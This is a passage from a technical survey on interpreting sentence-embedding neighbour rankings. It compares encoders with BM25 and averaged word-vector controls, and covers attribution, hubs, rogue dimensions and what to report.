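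Chen and colleagues then shuffled the words of each question and counted how often the top 20 passages contained an answer. BM25 ignores word order, so it stayed at 62.3%. The two imitators each fell by 0.1 points, from 60.9% and 62.7%, so they had learned to ignore word order too. DPR fell from 77.4% to 69.4%.

DPR therefore uses word order, but its shuffled result is still seven points better than BM25's, which is nearly half of its original lead. DPR has an RBO of only 0.1 with BM25. Much of that difference could come from matching related words, which averaged word vectors also capture, rather than from reading sentences as a whole. Running the word-vector ranking on the same questions would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

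Shuffled questions are unlike anything in DPR's training data, so some of the drop in score may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost word order. The score also counts only whether an answer appears in the top 20, so the rest of the list could change completely without affecting it. For a neighbour list, the RBO between the results for the original and shuffled queries would be a better measure. Averaged word vectors would always score 1 because they ignore word order.

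Chen and colleagues built the imitator mainly to improve DPR, which tends to miss rare names. Asked who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, for instance, it fails to match the character's name. They joined the two models' vectors end to end, with a weight μ on the imitator's part of the query vector. The dot product of the joined vectors is then

$$\text{score}(q,p)=\text{score}_{\text{DPR}}(q,p)+\mu\,\text{score}_{\text{imitator}}(q,p)$$

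On Natural Questions, the combination found an answer in the top 20 for 82.2% of questions, compared with 78.3% for DPR alone and 79.8% for two separately trained copies of DPR joined in the same way. The sum also makes the combined ranking easier to explain, because one can see how much of a passage's score came from the part that imitates BM25. This doesn't fully separate word matching from the rest of the score, since DPR's own score may also reward shared words.

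### Dividing the score among pairs of words

With averaged word vectors, the score is a sum over word pairs, so it is easy to split into each pair's contribution. In the dog-and-man example, the query was "the dog bit the man", and candidate C, "the dog sat by the man", scored 0.67. The pairs "dog" and "dog" and "man" and "man" each contribute about 0.33, and all other pairs contribute nothing.

A transformer mixes information between tokens in every layer, so its score is no longer a plain sum of this kind. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) found a way to divide it anyway. They start from a reference input made only of padding, the blank tokens that fill unused space, and subtract its vector from every sentence vector, so that the reference has a score of zero with everything. They then move from the reference to the real sentence in small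 steps, calculating at each step how much a small change in each input number changes each number in the sentence vector.

The principle is the same as in elementary calculus, where the total change in a function equals its average slope times the distance travelled. If **a** and **b** are the inputs for the two sentences, **r** stands for the matching references, and J is the table of average slopes, then

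$$\text{score}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{r}_a)_i\,\big(J_a^{\top}J_b\big)_{ij}\,(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{r}_b)_j$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of input numbers, one from each sentence. Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives a table whose entries sum to the score. In one example with a score of 0.82, the table linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, a combination that an average of word vectors could not represent.

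A short list of the most important word pairs can be badly misleading for an individual sentence. On 1,000 test pairs, the largest 5% of entries added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because many entries are negative and cancel others out. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the entries to bring the deviation below 5%. The largest entries most often involved nouns and verbs.

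The exact version of the method requires adjusting and retraining the encoder, with the dot product in place of cosine similarity. For the best encoder, Möller and colleagues report that this slightly lowered the correlation with human ratings, from 87.6 to 85.9, when both versions were scored by cosine. With the dot product, which is the score the method explains, the correlation was only 82.6. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a later, approximate version that needs no retraining and correlates fairly well with the exact one. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Möller, Tilli and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a model that compares captions with images.

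Second, an accurate result can require a very large number of steps. For the best encoder, 50 steps were enough when the inputs were the token vectors at layer nine, but 2,500 were too few for the earliest layers. Many of the tables therefore describe token vectors from late layers, which already contain information from the rest of the sentence. Part of the size of an entry labelled "coffee" may come from the words around "coffee".

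### From a score to a rank

A score explains a rank only in comparison with other scores. In the dog-and-man example, C ranks above the paraphrase B, "a hound attacked a person". Subtracting C's contributions from B's for each word of the query shows where the difference lies:

| Query word | Contribution to B | Contribution to C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| man | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
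| bit | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Total | 0.61 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

*Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) calculates this kind of difference for encoders that write out reasoning before they produce the query's vector. For each reasoning token, the paper subtracts the token's contribution to the score of a similar but wrong candidate from its contribution to the score of the correct one. A token with a negative result favours the wrong candidate, even if it adds a lot to both scores.

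In the table, "hound" and "person" are weaker matches than "dog" and "man", but this is only half of the reason B loses. In the original example, B falls behind only after the division by vector length, which reduces every entry in its column. No entry in the table shows this effect. Möller and colleagues make the same point about their method, which can identify the pairs that matter to a score "but not why" they do.

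Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, looked for general preferences instead of explaining single scores. They built sets of sentences with controlled words and grammar, and fitted a regression that predicts the cosine similarity of two sentences from the properties they share. Almost every property is coded as 1 or 0, so the regression weights can be compared directly to see which properties matter most. Sharing the nouns that name the participants mattered more than sharing the verb, long modifiers or other additions. It made little difference which participant was the subject and which the object.

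This fits the caption tests, in which encoders detected replaced objects far more reliably than swapped ones. It also suggests ranking the candidates by shared nouns alone as a control for neighbour lists. If that ranking matches the encoder's more closely than the full word-vector ranking does, the encoder probably gives nouns more weight than the averages do.

### Reading a vector as a list of words

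Attribution works with the words that are in the sentences. Projection onto the vocabulary can also turn up words that are not. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and its last layer turns a token's vector into a probability for every word or piece of a word that it knows. Ram and colleagues proposed in 2023 to pass a retriever's vector for a whole text through this layer:

$$\mathbf{p}=\text{softmax}\big(\text{head}(\mathbf{e})\big)$$

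Here **e** is the text's vector, "head" is BERT's word-predicting layer, and softmax turns its outputs into probabilities. The most probable words serve as a readable summary of the vector. If "cheese" ranked high for both a question about Swiss food and a passage about vacherin, that would suggest a link between them that neither text states. The method trains no new classifier, unlike the token-identity probes used to study individual layers.

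A sensible list of words doesn't establish that those words determined the ranking, because cosine similarity uses every direction in the vector, including any that hardly affect the word-predicting layer's output. The method also requires a vector that this layer can turn into meaningful words. EmbeddingGemma, for example, passes its average through two more linear steps, and there is no reason to expect the original model's word-predicting layer to produce meaningful words from the result.

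### Changing one word

Unlike the methods so far, an edit test changes a sentence and measures the effect. For a neighbour list, one changes a word in a candidate sentence, computes the sentence's new vector, keeps all other candidates fixed and looks up the new rank. If "vacherin" mattered to the Swiss food ranking, replacing it with the name of another product should lower the passage's rank.

Editing a word may not change the score by that word's share of it. Attribution gave "man" 0.33 of C's score of 0.67. Deleting the word leaves "the dog sat", which scores 0.41, a loss of 0.26. The deletion removes a match, but it also shortens the candidate, which makes the remaining match count for more. It also leaves the description of the scene incomplete, and deleting a word from other sentences can easily make them ungrammatical.

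*Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (2026) replaces words instead of deleting them. The program replaces a phrase in one sentence with a word or phrase from the other, and tries every combination. If two sentences have a similarity of 0.6 and one replacement raises it to 1.0, the replaced phrase accounts for the whole 0.4 difference. The test is less informative when two differences depend on each other, as when one sentence has both "not" and an opposite word, because neither replacement alone makes the meanings match.

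Some words change similarities whatever the sentences are about. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) searches for such tokens by inserting each one into one sentence of many pairs and recording

$$\Delta=\text{sim}(s_1,s_2')-\text{sim}(s_1,s_2)$$

where s₂′ is the second sentence with the token added. The paper's score rises with the size and frequency of the increases and falls with those of the decreases. It also falls if the token is close in meaning to the first sentence, since a related word ought to raise the similarity. The same calculation makes a useful control. If adding "cheese" to a candidate moves it up the list for a query about Swiss food, one should check that adding it doesn't have the same effect for queries about tax law.

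To find out what an encoder learned, it is most useful to edit a candidate sentence and compare how its place changes in both rankings. If replacing a word moves the candidate from third to fortieth place in both, the individual words can explain the fall. Reversing roles, as in changing "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog", leaves the word-vector ranking unchanged, so any change in the encoder's ranking must come from something other than the individual words.

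### Quotations in searches for Arabic poems

*What the Query Remembers*, the study of searches for classical Arabic poems, provides the most thorough test of this kind. It edited the queries instead of the candidates. The researchers wrote 244 queries for a collection of 4,687 poems, as if searching for a poem they half remembered. Eighty of the queries contained at least three consecutive words from the poem.

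They made two kinds of edit. To each of the 164 queries without a quotation, they added half a verse from the poem. In 79 of the 80 queries with one, a member of the team reworded the quotation by hand, keeping the content, the names and the approximate length. The last query was nothing but a quotation. The table shows how often the right poem was among the first five results:

| Queries | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | gte |
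|---|---|---|---|
| Without a quotation | 0.622 | 0.646 | 0.457 |
| With half of the first verse added | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.841 |
| With half of the last verse added | 1.000 | 0.774 | 0.561 |
| With a quotation | 1.000 | 0.861 | 0.785 |
| With the quotation reworded | 0.646 | 0.671 | 0.405 |

Rewording the queries gives clearer evidence than adding a verse, because an added verse supplies new information as well as matching words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 19 points although the content of the queries had hardly changed, so part of its success had depended on the exact words. BM25, which only matches words, lost 35 points, and gte, a smaller encoder, lost 38, so an encoder can depend on quoted words as much as BM25 does.

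Simply deleting the shared words would have exaggerated the effect. When the researchers tried this as a check, the average query shrank from 10.9 words to 6.4 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 41 points, much of which must be due to the missing information.

BM25 gained equally from a half-verse taken from any part of the poem, while the encoders gained most from the first verse and least from the last. The reason is unclear. The pattern resembles the preference for early text described above, but the index split each poem into overlapping three-verse chunks, so a last verse was never far from the start of its chunk.

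The researchers also replaced each verse being searched with a short explanation written by a language model. For each query, they recorded how the number of shared words changed and whether the right poem became easier to find. On a second collection, with more abstract queries, the rank correlation between these two changes was 0.61 for BM25 and 0.17 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For all nine encoders, the change in cosine similarity between query and text was a better indicator of whether the poem became easier to find than the change in shared words.

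The correlation of −0.73 between an encoder's capability and its dependence on shared words, mentioned earlier, comes from this analysis of the second collection (p = 0.025). With only nine models, one or two unusual ones could have produced it. The explanations also differ from the verses in style, grammar and clarity, so this experiment isolates the effect of wording less cleanly than the one with reworded quotations.

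### Simple rankings and training-data attribution

Training-data attribution is used to find which training examples made a language model produce a certain output. Its methods rank the examples by estimated influence, and people judge the rankings much as they judge nearest neighbours, by reading the top of the list. Here, too, an example may rank highly because it shares words with the output.

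*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 ways of producing such rankings. Four use gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model. Three use the model's internal vectors or attention patterns, two use separate sentence encoders, and three use BM25, tf-idf or the Jaccard index. The comparison covers 35 fine-tuned models, with 1,000 training examples for each.

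Methods of different types mostly disagreed. One test took random pairs of examples and used the difference in one method's scores to predict which example another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Among methods of different types, only pairings of a word-matching method with a sentence encoder exceeded 65%. Gradient methods therefore don't simply reproduce a ranking by shared words or by an encoder's cosine similarity.

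The 65% accuracy indicates weak agreement at most. The predictor's only input is one number, so it can only follow the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy should therefore be roughly (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau, and 65% corresponds to a tau of about 0.3 or −0.3. Some gradient methods predicted each other's choices well even though their rankings had almost no correlation on average, possibly because one method's order was roughly reversed for some of the outputs.

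Schoenegger and Roth also read the five nearest examples for four of the methods. BM25 often picked examples that shared a standard instruction or prompt template, while the gradient and encoder methods more often found examples with a similar kind of task or answer. These methods also made some odd matches, sometimes putting refusals of unsafe requests next to questions about the model's knowledge cutoff.

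The study is a limited test of simple controls. Its version of BM25 describes each text by its BM25 scores against all the training examples and compares these lists of scores, rather than ranking examples by their direct match with the output. Two texts can therefore be close because they both resemble the same third text. The study also has no ranking by averaged word vectors, which would show how much of the agreement between word matching and sentence encoders extends to related words. And because Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any model without the top-ranked examples, it is unclear which method found the examples that mattered when the methods disagreed.

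## How the corpus, the word vectors and the cosine change the result

The same encoder's nearest neighbours can closely match the ranking by averaged word vectors in one study and hardly match it in another. The difference may come from the sentences in the corpus, the word vectors used for the control, or a few large vector components that dominate the cosine.

### What the corpus contains

A neighbour list can only contain sentences from the corpus. In the dog-and-man example, A is the reversed sentence, B is the paraphrase, and C has the dog sitting by the man. Leaving out one candidate completely changes how well the word vectors and the imagined encoder agree:

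| Candidates | Word-vector order | Encoder's order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A, C, B | B, A, C | −0.33 |
| A and C | A, C | A, C | 1 |
| B and C | C, B | B, C | −1 |

A corpus that seldom expresses the same thing in different words makes every encoder's ranking look exactly like the word-vector ranking, because the best candidates for a query without a paraphrase are sentences that repeat its words. Adding known paraphrases with low lexical overlap to the corpus, as Lin and Smith did with news sentences, shows whether an encoder can find them.

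The corpus also affects what a reader thinks the neighbours have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, the single numbers that make up BERT's vectors. The top sentences for neuron 221 suggested different concepts in different corpora. In any one corpus, a neuron could seem to encode a simple concept when it was responding to something far more complex. The same was true of linear combinations of neurons, which correspond to directions in the vector space. The paper attributes this partly to the geometry of that space and partly to the corpora, which each cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

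A neighbour list can create the same illusion. Once all vectors have length 1, ranking by cosine similarity picks the sentences that extend furthest in the query's direction. If the neighbours in a news corpus are all about falling prices, the encoder may be responding to prices, to falls or to the style of financial reports, and a corpus of novels might give a different impression. A mixed corpus helps, but *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which used one, says the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. It is safer to run the same queries on several corpora and report the results for each separately.

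### Hubs

A hub is a sentence that appears among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that the imbalance in how often sentences appear as neighbours grows with the number of dimensions, and warns that hubs can turn up in the results of many unrelated queries.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, measured hubs with three simple statistics. They study how words change in meaning, so their vectors represent single uses of a word, and each use has a nearest neighbour among the uses from another period. The table gives averages over several languages and encoders:

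| Statistic | Average |
|---|---|
| Share of uses whose nearest neighbour is the single most popular one | 0.27 |
| Share of uses that are never a nearest neighbour | 0.62 |
| Uses per nearest neighbour, among those that serve as one at least once | 2.9 |

Goworek and Dubossarsky consider these effects moderate. For comparison, if each use's neighbour were chosen at random from an equally large set, about 37% of that set would never be chosen.

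For longer lists, Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, count how many texts have a text x among their k nearest neighbours. This count, N_k(x), averages k over the whole corpus, so a few very high counts force many others to be low. The skewness of the counts summarises the imbalance. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few texts have very high counts. At k = 10, four widely used encoders had the following values:

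| Encoder | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 7.58 | 1.90 | 2.12 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 11.45 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 11.53 | 1.81 | 2.02 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 6.61 | 1.93 | 2.08 |

The corpus made far more difference than the encoder. Part of the problem was that 268 of the posts in 20 Newsgroups are empty or contain only white space. Ten of these appeared in more than 100 neighbour lists each, and 252 appeared in none. The empty posts presumably all get the same vector, so a program that needs ten neighbours must choose among them by some arbitrary rule, and it probably chose the same ten every time. Removing duplicates would have removed these hubs.

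Other hubs arise because texts near the centre of the data tend to be close to many others. In simulated data with 768 dimensions, scaling every vector to length 1 reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37, but only if the data were centred on zero. Cosine similarity already ignores length, so the remaining risk for a neighbour list is that all the vectors share a direction. The sentences closest to that direction are then close to all the others.

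Using the vector of the opening marker to represent a text can concentrate the results on very few passages. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test with 6,980 queries, 100,000 passages and ten results per query, in which this kind of pooling left 97.45% of the passages out of every list. About 2,550 passages therefore filled all 69,800 places, whereas random results would have left out about half of the passages.

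Hubs can raise the overlap between two rankings even if the rankings have nothing else in common. Let w_x be the share of queries with sentence x in their word-vector top k, and m_x the same share for the encoder. If the lists are otherwise unrelated, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x}w_x\,m_x$$

At k = 10, one sentence that appears in 30% of both kinds of list adds 0.3 × 0.3/10, or 0.009, to the overlap expected by chance. That is 900 times the chance overlap for a corpus of a million sentences without hubs. Comparing the word-vector list for one query with the encoder's list for a different, randomly chosen query gives an easy estimate of the effect, because any overlap between those lists can't come from the individual query.

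Nielsen and Hansen recommend correcting for hubs when the skewness is above about 3. Their best method reshapes the values in each dimension into a standard bell curve, then scores two texts by how likely each is to be the other's nearest neighbour. On 20 Newsgroups, it reduced the skewness to about 2, and a nearest-neighbour topic classifier made 7% to 9% fewer errors. It made little difference on the other two corpora. Hubs aren't always mistakes, though. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly tried to remove hubs without checking whether they do harm. A short sentence such as "He nodded" may be a reasonable neighbour for many lines in a novel.

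### When a few dimensions dominate the cosine

Cosine similarity adds up one term for each dimension, so a dimension with very large values can outweigh hundreds of others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such dimensions rogue dimensions. They calculated the cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens, removed the dimension that contributed most, and calculated it again. The table shows how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones could explain:

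| Vectors | Variation explained without the top dimension |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 98.7% |
| BERT, input vectors | 99.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 4.6% |
| XLNet (another transformer), layer 12 | 2.8% |

In BERT's layer 11, one dimension out of 768 almost entirely determined which tokens looked similar. Such "rogue" dimensions often responded to full stops or to the first position in the input. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing them hardly changed the models' predictions. A model such as BERT, which wasn't trained for similarity, may therefore disagree with word vectors because of a dimension that tracks punctuation, even though the rest of its vector would have agreed.

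There are two common corrections. Centring subtracts the corpus's average vector **μ** from every vector. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation σ:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose the first dimension has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, and the other two have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The query is (10, 2, 0). Candidate X, (10, 0, 2), matches it only in the first dimension, and candidate Y, (3, 2, 0), matches it only in the other two.

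| Vectors | Similarity to X | Similarity to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Centred | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Standardised | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Centring removes the first dimension's large average but not its large spread, so that dimension still decides the order. Standardising reverses the order. Timkey and van Schijndel saw the same problem in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where centring did little to bring word similarities closer to human ratings but standardising helped.

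Removing the strongest directions from every encoder would be a mistake, because a direction with a large spread may carry useful information. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets. The results depended on the share of the total variance in the dimension with the most variance. This share was above 1% in nine encoders, including GPT-2, where it was 41%. For these nine, removing the ten strongest directions raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and the datasets' labels from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions barely changed the results. For the other ten encoders, removing the strongest directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, and no other measure beat cosine by a useful margin.

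Most encoders trained for sentence similarity were in the second group, but E5-Mistral-7B was in the first, at 2.6%, so checking the share is safer than relying on how a model was trained. The average similarity of random pairs is a poorer guide to whether cosine will work well. It was 0.70 for E5-large, yet cosine worked as well as any alternative, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order.

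The effect of standardising can also depend on the sentences. In their study of idioms, He and colleagues correlated similarities before and after standardising. For a multilingual version of Sentence-BERT, the rank correlation was at least 0.95 on every set of sentences. For LLaMA2 it was 0.96 on natural English sentences but only 0.65 on neutral ones.

### Rank correlation for averaged word vectors

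The control can have the same weakness as the encoder. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, treated a word vector as a list of 300 measurements and asked how strongly two such lists correlate. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

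Here x̄ is the average of the numbers *within* one vector, whereas centring subtracts an average over the whole corpus. If x̄ and ȳ are zero, the formula is the same as for cosine similarity. Both are close to zero in word2vec, GloVe and fastText, so the two measures gave almost identical results.

Cosine similarity therefore shares a well-known weakness of Pearson's correlation, which is that a single extreme value can hide the relation between the rest. Spearman's correlation avoids this by replacing each number with its rank in the vector, so an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest. Zhelezniak and colleagues scored averaged word vectors both ways. The table gives correlations with human ratings on STS 2016, times 100:

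| Averaged vectors | Cosine similarity | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 51.4 | 62.1 |
| fastText | 64.3 | 73.0 |
| word2vec | 64.7 | 64.6 |

Word2vec gained nothing from rank correlation because its values roughly follow a bell curve. The averages of GloVe and fastText vectors contained extreme values. Most individual fastText vectors didn't, but those of many common words did, and common words occur in almost every sentence. On MSRpar, one of the 2012 datasets, however, rank correlation lowered GloVe's result from 42.6 to 35.9.

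These differences can change what we conclude about an encoder. The transformer version of the Universal Sentence Encoder scored 74 on the same test, 23 points ahead of GloVe averages with cosine similarity but only one point ahead of fastText averages with rank correlation.

### Which word vectors to use

Word vectors trained on different text cover different words and senses. The English vectors that Mu and Viswanath (2017) tested in *All-but-the-Top* included one set covering three million words and another covering only 68,430. With a small vocabulary, a control that skips words without vectors may ignore the names that distinguish one news sentence from another. Vectors built from pieces of words can represent those names, but spelling also affects them, as in Lin and Smith's comparison.

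Mu and Viswanath also found that the vectors in each set have a large part in common. In GloVe, the average vector was 38% as long as a typical word vector, and the strongest remaining directions largely reflected word frequency. Averaging makes this shared part stronger, as in the earlier example. To reduce it, Mu and Viswanath subtract the average vector from every word vector, then remove the few strongest remaining directions, about three for vectors of 300 numbers. This improved sentence similarity results by an average of 4% across 21 datasets.

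Arora and colleagues' correction removes a direction computed from the sentences under study. Mu and Viswanath point out that in a collection of headlines, that direction may encode what news reports have in common. Adding other sentences to the corpus can therefore change the word-vector ranking of the same candidates, which can't happen if the correction uses only the vocabulary.

A third option is to average the encoder's own input vectors, which it looks up for each token before the first layer. This control uses the same word pieces as the encoder and tests what the later layers add. But plain cosine can work well on a model's input vectors and badly on its later layers, as the results for BERT show. One should therefore check whether a difference between the two rankings remains after standardising the vectors before attributing it to what the layers have learned about sentences.

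### Single words as input

Another way to get word vectors is to pass single words through a sentence encoder. Model2Vec, a tool for making small, fast models, does this for a whole vocabulary and then compresses the vectors. This is risky because single words are unusual input for encoders, which learn mostly from sentences.

Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven encoders on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs with human similarity ratings. Each encoder received either the bare word or the word after the phrase "Represent the semantic concept:". The table gives rank correlations with the ratings for four of them:

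| Encoder | Bare word | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| voyage-3 | −0.07 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Vectors made with voyage-3 from words without any context would be almost useless as a control, and any encoder would appear to have learned a great deal by comparison. Even adding a space before the word lowered OpenAI's result from 0.57 to 0.49. Wada and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging each word's vectors over 100 sentences.

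One-word candidates can also make the comparison hard to interpret. In the table by Hill and colleagues, summed word vectors matched a long sentence to "Louder." If an encoder ranks such a candidate much lower, the reason may be that the match is poor, or it may be that the encoder handles single words badly.

### Choosing the examples

With enough queries, striking examples are easy to find. If an encoder finds an impressive paraphrase for one query in 20 by luck, 160 queries will produce about eight, enough for a table like the one in *Skip-Thought Vectors*. Readers also tend to see patterns where there are none. In the study of BERT's neurons, people reported a pattern in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A useful check is to mix the neighbours from both rankings with random candidates and have someone judge them without knowing where each came from.

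Choosing the control after seeing the results is misleading. With three sets of word vectors, four weighting schemes and two similarity measures, there are 24 possible controls, and the weakest will make the encoder look best. Researchers should choose the main control in advance and report the results for the others too.

### What to report

Lin and Smith's results hardly changed with k or with the sample of queries, but they come from one news corpus. For other text, readers need enough detail to judge how far the result depends on these choices:

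| Choice | What to state |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Source, size, treatment of duplicates and empty texts, and whether it contains paraphrases with low lexical overlap |
| Queries | Number, sampling method, and the rule for choosing any printed examples |
| Depth | The value of k, or of p for RBO, and results for at least one other value |
| Word vectors | Training text, share of the corpus's words that have a vector, and use of word pieces |
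| Weighting | Stop words, idf or SIF weights, and any direction removed |
| Similarity | Cosine or rank correlation, any centring or standardising, and the share of variance in the largest dimension |
| Baselines | Overlap with averaged word vectors, an exact-match method, an untrained copy of the encoder and a closely related encoder, plus the overlap for mismatched queries |
| Matched cases | Results for candidates that differ in meaning but share equally many words with the query |
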